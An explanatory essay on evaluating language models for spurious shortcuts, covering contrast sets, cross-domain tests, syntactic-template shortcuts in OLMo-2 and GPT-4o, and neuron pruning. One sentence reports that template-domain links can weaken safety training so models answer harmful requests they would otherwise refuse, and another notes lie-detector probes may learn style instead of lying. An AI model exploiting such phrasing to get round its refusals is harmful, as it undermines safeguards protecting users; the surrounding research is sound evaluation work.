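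*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. Each contrast set is a group of edits to one original example that change its correct answer. Experts wrote the edits without looking at any model's answers, to avoid fitting the test to one model's quirks. The paper reports accuracy and also consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

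BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. A model for DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a paragraph, fell from a score of 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. People did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), but they lost nearly 7 points on one reading dataset, so some of the models' losses on that dataset may reflect harder questions.

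A test needs both edits that keep the correct answer and edits that change it. A model that always answers "positive" passes every edit of the first kind and fails the second. A model that responds to "greasy" may still be influenced by "sushi". Gardner's team also points out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failure reveals a fault, but success can't establish that the model has none, because no set covers every possible edit. Consistency, the share of sets a model gets entirely right, also falls as sets get larger. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each example right, it gets 81% of pairs fully right and 59% of sets of five.

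For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. A team that suspects one cue could learn something from far fewer examples.

### Leaving one domain out

A team can test transfer without naming a cue by training on several domains, testing on one it has left out, and repeating until each domain has been left out once. This is closer to real use than a challenge set, but a large drop in performance doesn't identify the cause.

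A small drop is easier to misread, because a model can rely on a cue and still transfer well if every domain contains it. On MNLI, DIIN scored 77.0% on genres that appeared in the training data and 76.5% on genres that didn't. But crowd workers had written the hypotheses in both test sets by the same procedure. The hypothesis-only classifier's score also fell only slightly in the new genres, from 53.9% to 52.3%, and DIIN scored about 64% on the Hard examples in both sets.

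The cue can even work better in the new data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a hypothesis-only BERT on SNLI and found that it scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Changing the language doesn't fully remove the cues either. On inference data translated into Indigenous languages of the Americas, *AmericasNLI* (2021) got up to 44.2% from hypotheses alone, where chance is about 33%. The held-out domain should therefore differ in how people produced the data as well as in subject.

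The number of domains also limits what the results can show about transfer. A leave-one-out test on four domains gives four observations of transfer, even if each domain contains thousands of examples.

### A full table of sources and targets

A full table has a row for each training source and a column for each test target. Zhang and colleagues made a small one with DIIN. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well the model picks out paraphrases, and 100 is perfect.

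| Training data | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs from Quora | PAWS pairs from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 95.2 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Quora and Quora PAWS | 95.3 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Quora and Wikipedia PAWS | 95.3 | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| Quora and both kinds of PAWS | 95.1 | 87.0 | 93.4 |

The four models' ordinary Quora scores hardly differ, so a team could not have chosen between the models from those scores alone. The PAWS columns show that some, but not all, of what the model learned from one source carried over to the other.

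The table also gives both the source drop and the target drop. The target drops are similar: the model trained on Quora PAWS scores 22.4 points below a Wikipedia-trained model on Wikipedia, and the model trained on Wikipedia PAWS scores 19.3 points below a Quora-trained model on Quora. The source drops make the Wikipedia model look much less robust, because it loses 34.4 points when it moves to Quora, while the Quora model loses 7.3 when it moves to Wikipedia. Most of this asymmetry comes from DIIN's lower scores on Quora PAWS in general. That set has about a quarter as much training data, and paraphrases are rarer in it, which tends to lower this measure.

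However, a full table for n domains requires labelled training and test data in every domain, n trained models and n² test results. A team interested in one target needs only that target's column, and often just two models, one trained on the source and one on the target.

### When two features agree in training

Real data rarely show which of two rules a training method would prefer if both worked equally well. Researchers can test this directly by making two features agree throughout training and separating them afterwards. For example, they train a classifier to tell Spanish computer code from English prose, then give it Spanish prose and English code. If it groups the Spanish prose with the Spanish code, it learned language. If it groups it with the English prose, it learned the difference between code and prose. (The coin that always sat at the end of the level was the same design in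 a video game.)

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, ranging from language and capital letters to flattery and lying. For each pair, the experimenters measured how strongly the classifier favoured feature A over feature B on the separated examples. A single number per feature, its strength s, predicted the result fairly well:

margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

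A feature's strength works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. When the experimenters estimated strengths without using the pair being predicted, the stronger feature won in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and flattery were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on lies that all share a style could therefore detect the style instead.

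For probes, there is a simple explanation. Suppose that turning on feature A shifts the model's average activation by a vector a, and feature B shifts it by b. In training the two always appear together, so the classes differ by a + b, and the probe looks along that direction. On an example with A but not B, its score relative to the midpoint is

½(a + b) · (a − b) = ½(|a|² − |b|²)

The probe relies on A when a is longer than b, meaning that A moves the activations more than B does. This difference in length explained fine-tuning much less well, and the two methods' rankings of feature strength correlated at only 0.63. A feature's prominence inside a model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning will make the model rely on it.

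The design can't show how often real training data contain such a perfect tie. Its results are also unstable when the features are about equally strong. In roughly 40% of those fine-tuning runs, the model gave nearly every input the same label, and retraining sometimes changed which feature it relied on. An AI system carried out most of the experiments and nobody checked its code in detail, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

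### Choosing settings on the target

Using examples from the target domain to make choices spoils a cross-domain test. In pruning, those choices include how many neurons to remove, from which layers, and which of several attempts to keep. If a team had made the 100 BERT runs and kept the one that scored best on subject-object swaps, it would have reported 66% for a recipe that averages 19%. The chosen model is better at those sentences, and choosing it might be sensible, but its score is weak evidence of how the recipe would do in a domain whose examples weren't used to make choices.

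Tuning on the groups used for testing has a similar effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which studies image classifiers, selects settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, as earlier work did. One rival method had slightly better worst-group accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species within the minority group changed. So a high worst-group score may depend on the validation and test groups being similar.

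*Beyond Invariance* (2022) tunes each method on worst-group accuracy for its worst-group results and on average accuracy for its average results. The two scores listed for a method can therefore come from different models, and possibly no single model achieves both.

The remedy is to use at least three domains: one for training, one for choosing settings, and one that nobody examines until the settings are final.

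### When nobody knows what the model trained on

Distinguishing in-domain from cross-domain tests requires knowing the source domain. This was already uncertain for BERT, which had been trained on a huge amount of text before MNLI. BERT did better on HANS than some older models, and McCoy and colleagues could not rule out that the extra text, rather than BERT's design, was the reason. A general-purpose model that answers from a prompt may have no known training set to compare with. HANS and PAWS have also been public since 2019, so a newer model may have been trained on them or on similar examples.

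A team that fine-tunes a model can still treat the fine-tuning data as the source if it says so and doesn't claim the target was new to the model. Newly written examples give better evidence of transfer. Pairs of original and edited examples also help, but memorization can distort the results. A model that has memorized the answer to a published example may get the original right and the edited version wrong, which looks like reliance on a cue. Editing newly written examples avoids this problem.

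### Cues that partly matter

Negation words are a cue in MNLI, but they also change what sentences mean. "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me" because of the word "never". A model that ignored negation completely would do worse at the task, so a repair shouldn't score higher on a test for making the model insensitive to it.

A negation test is better if it includes both examples where negation determines the answer and examples where it doesn't. A good repair should improve accuracy on entailments that contain a negation word while keeping accuracy high on contradictions that depend on one. Pruning every neuron that responds to negation would probably lower accuracy on those contradictions.

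Removing examples that contain the cue doesn't solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting all the contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a new cue against contradiction. Deleting the Easy examples would also remove useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the cue across labels instead.

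### Matching the question to the test

| Question | Cheapest test that answers it | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model learned more than its training examples? | Random held-out split | The test examples contain the same cues |
| Does one part of the input give away the answer? | A small classifier that sees only that part | It misses cues in the relation between parts |
| Is accuracy lower where a known cue points the wrong way? | Existing test data sorted by cue and label | Small groups give noisy scores, and the groups may differ in other ways |
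| Does the model rely on that cue? | Edits that change the cue and keep the answer | A faulty edit may change the answer as well |
| Does the model notice when the answer changes? | Edits that keep the cue and change the answer | Passing a few edits doesn't show that the model would pass others |
| Does the model fail on a pattern that is rare in its test data? | A challenge set with cue-aligned and cue-conflicting halves | The model may have learned the templates |
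| Does a result hold for the recipe or only for one run? | Several training runs on the same challenge set | In-domain scores hide the differences |
| Which of two equally useful features does training favour? | Training data where they agree and test data where they separate | Real correlations are rarely perfect |
| Does performance carry over to an unfamiliar domain? | Training with that domain left out | All the domains may share a cue |
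| Is the target domain simply harder? | One extra model trained on the target | That model may use shortcuts of its own |
| Which domains transfer well to which others? | A full table of sources and targets | Scores in different columns may not be comparable |

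## Measuring a shortcut between sentence pattern and subject area

Sentence patterns are harder to notice in training data than cues such as negation words, because a pattern can recur without any particular word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether language models link sentence patterns to subject areas and then answer based on the pattern. Their evidence is much stronger for the models they fine-tuned themselves than for models trained by others.

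The study describes sentence patterns as syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions with this template in the training data ask which country a place is in, a model could learn to name the country whenever the template appears with a place name, whatever the other words are. Such a model would answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning. It would also answer "France" to a question with the same template about what people eat in Paris.

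The paper calls a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d when P(t | d) is much larger than P(t), meaning that the template is far more common in that domain than in the data as a whole. Parts of speech are only a rough guide to grammar. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) points out that two sentences can match tag for tag and still differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot" they describe the twist. In that study's manual check of samples, however, most templates corresponded to a single structure.

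### One template for each kind of fact

To control the link between template and domain, the team built a training set from T-REx, a collection of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, "country" and France. The set has 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects and covers 17 relations about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation counts as a domain and has its own template. The model reads a sentence up to the object and must supply the object.

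The sentences say only that the subject and object are related, because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the subject area. As a result, the model has little except the phrasing to indicate which fact should complete a sentence. For example, a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has a fundamental association with something could end in London, Europe or English. The template is therefore useful information in this training set, and arguably not an accidental cue. The experiment can show that models learn such a link when the training data encourage it, but not how often they learn one in ordinary training.

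The team wrote five versions of each prompt. These are the versions for the country relation:

| Version | What it keeps | Text around the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The training wording | [Subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonym | The template and the meaning | [Subject] is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | The template, with opposite words | [Subject] is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
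| Disfluent | The template, with random words | [Subject] operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | The meaning, with a different template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between [subject] and |

The cross-domain test puts facts from one relation into sentences written for another. For example, Paris becomes the subject of the sentence used for a work's genre, and "France" still counts as the right answer. A model that has linked each sentence pattern to its relation should do worse after this swap.

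### What the OLMo-2 models learned

The team fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap for the Instruct versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
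| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The base versions, which had no instruction training, gave similar results. Across all six models, the swap lowered accuracy on exact prompts by an average of 51 points.

Some of the wrong answers suggest how the swap misled the models. OLMo-2-7B completed the original sentence about Catalonia with "Spain". After the swap to a sentence from the relation that says what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province", which is close to a correct answer to the question that sentence had stood for in training.

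Larger models depended less on the template in one respect. Replacing the exact prompt with a paraphrase in the same domain lowered the score by 40 points at 1B, 17 at 7B and 10 at 13B. But the drop from the swap on exact prompts did not shrink with model size.

In this experiment, the Instruct models gave the expected answer to between 13% and 24% of in-domain disfluent (nonsense) prompts, so the Paris example is not typical. Zewe, writing for MIT News, reports instead that the models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense.

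### Separating a template from a memorised fact

The five versions are meant to distinguish a template shortcut from other things a model might have learned. Shaib and colleagues predict these patterns of accuracy:

| What the model learned | Accuracy in-domain | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase, low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
| Which entities go together | High on all five | High on all five |
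| The training prompts by heart | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| Words that go with a domain | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low on all five |
| A template that goes with a domain | High on antonym and disfluent as well as exact and synonym | Much lower |

A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France needs only the name "Paris", so changing the rest of the sentence should not affect its answer. OLMo-2's accuracy drops sharply after the swap, so memorised entities can't fully explain its results. Memorised prompts can't either, because accuracy hardly changes when synonyms replace the training words.

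The paper also gives a formal measure. Let M(e | p) be the probability that the model gives the correct entity e after prompt p. Let p⁺ be a prompt that keeps the template and the meaning, and p⁻ one that keeps the template and breaks the meaning. For a domain d, the measure is

R(d) = average over facts in d of [average M(e | p⁻) + average M(e | p⁺)]

The paper sets two necessary conditions for reliance on a template: accuracy on the p⁺ prompts must be high, and R must be much larger in-domain than cross-domain. They are not sufficient. Suppose a model never gives the expected answer to a meaning-breaking prompt, but its accuracy on meaning-preserving prompts falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after the swap. This model meets both conditions but has shown no tendency to answer from the template alone, so the results for each prompt version have to be read separately.

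Read that way, OLMo-2 doesn't quite match the template profile, because its accuracy on antonym prompts is high while its accuracy on disfluent prompts is low. One possible reason is that the antonym sentence keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the training sentence, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". The models may have linked these small words to the relation rather than the sequence of parts of speech. Another is that lacking a detachment is much the same as having a connection, so "France" is a reasonable answer to that antonym prompt. (Some other antonym prompts are clearer, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object.)

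The paraphrases also suggest that word choice matters. They do not follow the training templates, yet the 13B Instruct model's accuracy on them falls from 0.84 to 0.50 when the paraphrase comes from another domain. The experiment is good evidence that the models relied on phrasing tied to a domain, but weaker evidence that they relied on parts of speech.

### Testing models that other people trained

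In the synthetic experiment, the team knew which template went with which fact. For a model that is already trained, they usually don't know this, so they infer it from the model's answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the templates. Some datasets come with a fixed list of instruction wordings, and for others a program can find common sequences of parts of speech.
2. Put every example into every template, and write the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of each template.
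3. Run the exact prompts. A pairing of example and template counts as in-domain if the model answers correctly and as cross-domain if it doesn't. Drop any example that the model gets right with every template, because it has no cross-domain pairing.
4. Compare the two groups' accuracy on the other four versions.

For instance, if a model labels a tweet correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, the tweet is in-domain for the three templates that worked and cross-domain for the other two.

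The team applied this to parts of FlanV2, a collection of instruction-tuning data made by inserting examples into fixed templates. The task in Sentiment140 is to identify the sentiment of a tweet, and E-SNLI is a version of SNLI with written explanations. The table shows in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
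| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Sentiment140 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
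| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, E-SNLI | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |

Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on these two datasets. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the team could not confirm whether Llama-4 was trained on FlanV2. The team therefore calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

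Accuracy on synonym prompts falls in most rows, as expected from a template shortcut, but the other columns fit less well. OLMo-2-7B does badly on antonym and disfluent prompts even in-domain. Its accuracy on these prompts looks more like the profile for words tied to a domain on Sentiment140, and is about the same as guessing among three labels on E-SNLI. GPT-4o is twice as accurate on E-SNLI with random words in the instruction as with synonyms, which matches none of the profiles.

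The paper attributes Llama-4's nearly unchanged E-SNLI scores to memorisation of entities. Another possible explanation is that the model has largely learned the task, since it does better on synonyms and paraphrases than on antonyms and nonsense.

Another reason the antonym scores are ambiguous is that a low score can mean either that a model followed the instruction or that it misjudged the tweet. When asked what was not the attitude of a tweet whose original label was "positive", GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral". That is a sensible reply, but the expected answer was still "positive".

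Some of the comparisons probably rest on very few prompts. GPT-4o's eight scores on Sentiment140 all match fractions that 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain prompts would produce. If those were the group sizes, its 33-point drop on synonyms has a standard error of about 17 points.

The paper also reports that such links can weaken safety training, so that a model answers some harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

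### How much of the gap comes from selection

The more basic problem is that the model's own answers determine which prompts count as in-domain. Prompts the model gets right are easier on average, so it will tend to do better on reworded versions of them even if it has no template shortcut.

Suppose a model labels 100 easy tweets correctly 90% of the time and 100 hard ones correctly 30% of the time. Its success with each template is independent, and the choice of template doesn't affect its accuracy. Five templates give 1,000 pairings of tweet and template, and the model gets 450 of the easy pairings and 150 of the hard ones right. It labels about 59 of the easy tweets correctly with all five templates (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), so the procedure drops them. That leaves about 155 easy and 149 hard pairings in the in-domain group, compared with 50 easy and 350 hard ones in the cross-domain group.

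On a fresh set of synonym prompts, the expected accuracies are

in-domain: 0.51 × 90% + 0.49 × 30% ≈ 61%

cross-domain: 0.125 × 90% + 0.875 × 30% ≈ 38%

Selection alone has produced a gap of 23 points, so it could account for a good part of OLMo-2-7B's gaps on synonyms, which were 37 points on Sentiment140 and 15 on E-SNLI. The results also can't show how common the failure is, because they leave out the examples that a model always gets right, where the template made no difference.

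The paraphrases provide a rough way to tell a template shortcut from selection. A shortcut should produce a larger gap on synonyms, which keep the template, than on paraphrases, which don't. Selection should produce similar gaps on both. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B's gaps were 37 points for synonyms and 35 for paraphrases. On Newsroom, a summarisation dataset, they were 17 and 27. Only E-SNLI shows the difference expected from a shortcut, with gaps of 15 and 5. The synthetic experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, because its training data determined which template was in-domain.

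The team could do the same for OLMo-2's ordinary training data, which is public. A template would count as in-domain for Sentiment140 if the training data paired it with that dataset, and as cross-domain if the data paired it only with others. Easy and hard tweets would then be equally common in both groups. Where the training source is unknown, the team could run each exact prompt many times to get a success rate instead of a single right or wrong answer. Comparing the same tweet's rates across templates would separate the effect of the template from the difficulty of the tweet.

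### Later tests of related shortcuts

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used both known training data and repeated sampling to study links between the form of a prompt and the kind of response it gets. This effect is closely related to links between parts of speech and subject areas. Much of their work used Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers have released all the data they used to train it further.

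About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts are questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about people's actual inventions, the models rejected facts less often. This is direct evidence that the training examples caused the behaviour.

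In another test, they took 1,500 reasoning questions and added formatting from Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which ask for short answers. The new prompts did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Token use and accuracy changed little for Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, so the formatting had not simply made the questions harder.

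Murray and colleagues took the top 45 failure-causing prompts from each automated search, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 responses to every rewording. The average failure rates were mostly still in the tens of percent, too high for the original failures to have been flukes. The search also found failures in newer commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers could not trace these models' failures to particular training data.

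Models sometimes rely more on meaning than on phrasing. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences with the same grammatical structure but plausible or implausible content. As the nesting got deeper, the models relied more on plausibility and less on structure, with gaps of 25 points or more. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) is closer to the template result. It found that five models' errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were concentrated in questions with more complex sentences, and that rewording the questions more simply corrected some of the answers. But complex sentences are also harder for people to follow, so this doesn't show that unfamiliar templates caused the errors.

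Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Zewe, they want to test them in future work and try more varied templates in training. In the experiments in *The Dog the Cat Chased*, reasoning models were more accurate than the other models, but their written steps still sometimes favoured a plausible reading over the one the grammar required.

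## Pruning the neurons that drive confident answers

Rewording a prompt can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but not which neurons carry it. In 2025 Ali and colleagues proposed a way to find such neurons without first identifying the shortcut. Their method scores every neuron by how strongly it pushes the model towards the answer it is about to give, then removes the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer. In tests on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose on every English task, in two cases by more than 7 points on yes/no questions. The gains look real, but it is much less certain that the removed neurons carried spurious correlations.

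### Domain-specific mechanisms

Ali and colleagues suppose that a language model contains domain-specific mechanisms, which are pathways of neurons that were useful on earlier data but do harm on a new task. The term covers more than shortcuts, since even a slow, elaborate pathway that is reliable across all the original data counts if it misleads the model in the target domain.

They assume that removing some of the neurons in one of these pathways is enough to disable it, that existing methods for explaining a model's answers can locate those neurons, and that accuracy in the target domain will then rise. So they remove the most influential neurons, which they compare to the empty vessels that make the most noise in the proverb.

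In the restaurant example, some neurons might respond to "sushi" and push the answer strongly towards "negative", while others respond more weakly to praise. If the first group were pruned, the second would determine the answer. But in a model that gets most reviews right, the neurons that respond to praise will often be influential too. A measure of influence can't separate the two groups, so the method also has to search for places where removing influential neurons helps.

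### Scoring a neuron

For each question q, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that a later step converts into a probability. Write f(q)_y for the logit of token y. The method starts from the largest one:

M(q) = max f(q)_y, taken over all tokens y

This is the logit of the model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer is right, so this step needs no labels.

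To measure how much a neuron contributes to M(q), Ali and colleagues use integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one quantity changes slightly. It can be close to zero for something important if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual value. The original technique applied to inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Ali and colleagues apply it to a neuron's weight:

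IG(n_j, q) = ŵ_j ∫₀¹ [∂M(q; αŵ_j) / ∂w_j] dα

Here n_j is neuron j, ŵ_j is its weight after training, and w_j is the same weight as a variable. The number α runs from 0 to 1, and M(q; αŵ_j) is the top logit when the weight has only a fraction α of its trained size. The expression in brackets is how fast the top logit rises with the weight at that point. (A real neuron has thousands of incoming weights, but the principle is the same.)

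Take a model with one neuron, whose trained weight is 2, and suppose that the top logit depends on the weight as

M(w) = 5 + 4w − w²

The gradient is 4 − 2w, which is zero at w = 2. Judged by its gradient alone, the neuron does nothing. Along the path, though, w = 2α and the gradient is 4 − 4α, which averages 2 between α = 0 and α = 1. Multiplying by the weight gives

IG = 2 × 2 = 4

The logit is 9 with the neuron and 5 without it, so the neuron adds exactly 4, which matches its attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the attributions always sum to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. When only one quantity changes, its attribution must therefore equal the whole change.

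In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. With four steps, the gradients in the example are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.5 and give an attribution of 3 instead of the exact value of 4. With 16 steps, the attribution is 3.75.

The final score averages the attribution over N questions, of which Ali and colleagues normally use ten:

score(n_j) = (1/N) Σ IG(n_j, q_i)

As written, the formula scales one neuron at a time, which would require several runs of the model for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Ali and colleagues report that scoring all of them took 4.68 seconds per question, so their program presumably scales many neurons together. If so, a neuron's score only approximates the effect of removing it alone.

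A neuron can also contribute a lot to the top logit without making the model more confident, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A neuron that added 3 to every logit would get a high score without changing any probability. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, similarly point out that methods that score only the correct answer against the whole vocabulary can select neurons that raise the probability of right and wrong options together.

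### Choosing the layer and the share

The rest of the method is a search:

1. Draw ten examples at random from the target task's training data and score every neuron on them.
2. In one layer, remove the top-scoring 5% of neurons and measure the model's accuracy.
3. Restore them and repeat with 10%, 15% and so on up to 40%, and then do the same in every other layer.
4. Keep the layer and share with the highest accuracy.

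A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so the search removes between about 717 and 5,734 of them. The largest cut is only 1.25% of the model's neurons. Unlike layer pruning, this method leaves the rest of the layer in place.

Ali and colleagues say in the introduction and an appendix that this search uses the same ten examples that produced the scores, but in the method section they mention a held-out validation set. They also say the method doesn't rely on annotated labels. That is true of the scoring, but steps 2 to 4 need labels because measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers.

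### Accuracy before and after pruning

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after pruning. SST2 and SST5 involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with two and five labels respectively. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Balanced COPA involves choosing which of two statements is the more likely cause or effect of a third.

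| Task | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 63.11 → 63.78 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| MMLU | 44.90 → 49.68 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
| SST2 | 88.63 → 93.54 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
| SST5 | Not reported | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
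| BoolQ | 70.52 → 78.12 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
| Balanced COPA | 70.80 → 74.40 | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

Some of the small gains could be due to chance. Qwen's 0.6-point gain on Balanced COPA amounts to three questions out of 500. Llama-3.1's gain on BoolQ is about 234 questions out of roughly 3,270, far too many to be explained by chance in which questions were tested.

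Ali and colleagues compared pruning on Llama-2 with three families of methods that adjust a model's activations as it runs: inference-time intervention, contrastive activation addition, and SADI, which adapts the adjustment to each input. Pruning beat all of them on MMLU, SST2 and BoolQ, by less than 2 points over the best rival. On natural language inference, it scored below three of the five variants. Full fine-tuning, which used thousands of labelled examples or more, reached 90.07% on that task, against 63.78% for pruning. It also scored highest on BoolQ (88.75%) and SST2 (96.70%).

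Random pruning was the main control. On the three newer models, removing random neurons never changed accuracy by more than 0.04 points. It mostly had no effect on Llama-2 either, though it lowered accuracy on Balanced COPA by 4.8 points. So the benefit depends on which neurons are removed. Ali and colleagues don't say whether they also chose the best layer and share of neurons for random pruning. That would have been a fairer comparison, since targeted pruning had hundreds of attempts.

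### Which examples, and how many

Five examples were enough to raise Llama-2's accuracy by 6.20 points on BoolQ and 4.13 points on SST2. Ten examples gave the best results, and with 20, accuracy fell to 76.23% on BoolQ and 92.88% on SST2.

It mattered more whether the model had already answered the examples correctly. Ali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1:

| Examples used | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
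| None (unpruned model) | 75.19 | 88.87 |
| Chosen at random | 82.35 | 92.14 |
| All answered correctly | 85.25 | 92.14 |
| All answered incorrectly | 79.81 | 87.50 |

They suggest that confident correct answers expose the spurious mechanisms well, while errors have many different causes. That may be right, but the top BoolQ result is odd if the search used the same ten examples. The unpruned model already answers all ten correctly, so the search can only reject settings that lower the score. For that to produce a 10-point gain, a large share of the remaining settings must have improved accuracy on other examples.

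When the search uses ten examples that the model answered wrongly, the unpruned model scores zero on them, and the search selects for pruning settings that reverse the most answers. If there are only two possible answers, a setting could do this by making the model prefer the opposite word. On SST2, the result was worse than without pruning.

Another comparison gives a rough idea of the method's precision. In these models a neuron's response is the product of two numbers, a gate and a value, each computed from its own table of weights. Setting either number to zero silences the neuron, so under the exact formula the two tables should give identical scores and identical pruned models. Pruning by the gate weights gave 82.35% on BoolQ and 92.14% on SST2, while pruning by the value weights gave 81.84% and 91.02%. Ali and colleagues take this difference as a sign that domain-specific mechanisms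 sit in the gates, but it could equally come from approximation error or a different draw of examples.

### Can ten examples choose among 256 settings?

With 32 layers and eight shares, the search compares 256 settings. Suppose that pruning does nothing useful and every setting has a true accuracy of 75%. The probability that a given setting gets all ten examples right is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

On average, about 14 of the 256 settings (256 × 0.056) would get a perfect score by luck. This average holds even though neighbouring settings tend to succeed and fail together. A perfect score on the ten examples is therefore almost no evidence that a setting helps.

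A perfect score on ten examples is also a poor way to find a good setting among bad ones. A setting with a true accuracy of 82% gets ten out of ten with probability 0.137, only about 2.4 times as often as a setting at 75%. If ten of the 256 settings were that good and the others had stayed at 75%, the perfect scorers would include 1.4 good settings and 13.8 ordinary ones on average, so picking one of them at random would usually produce no gain.

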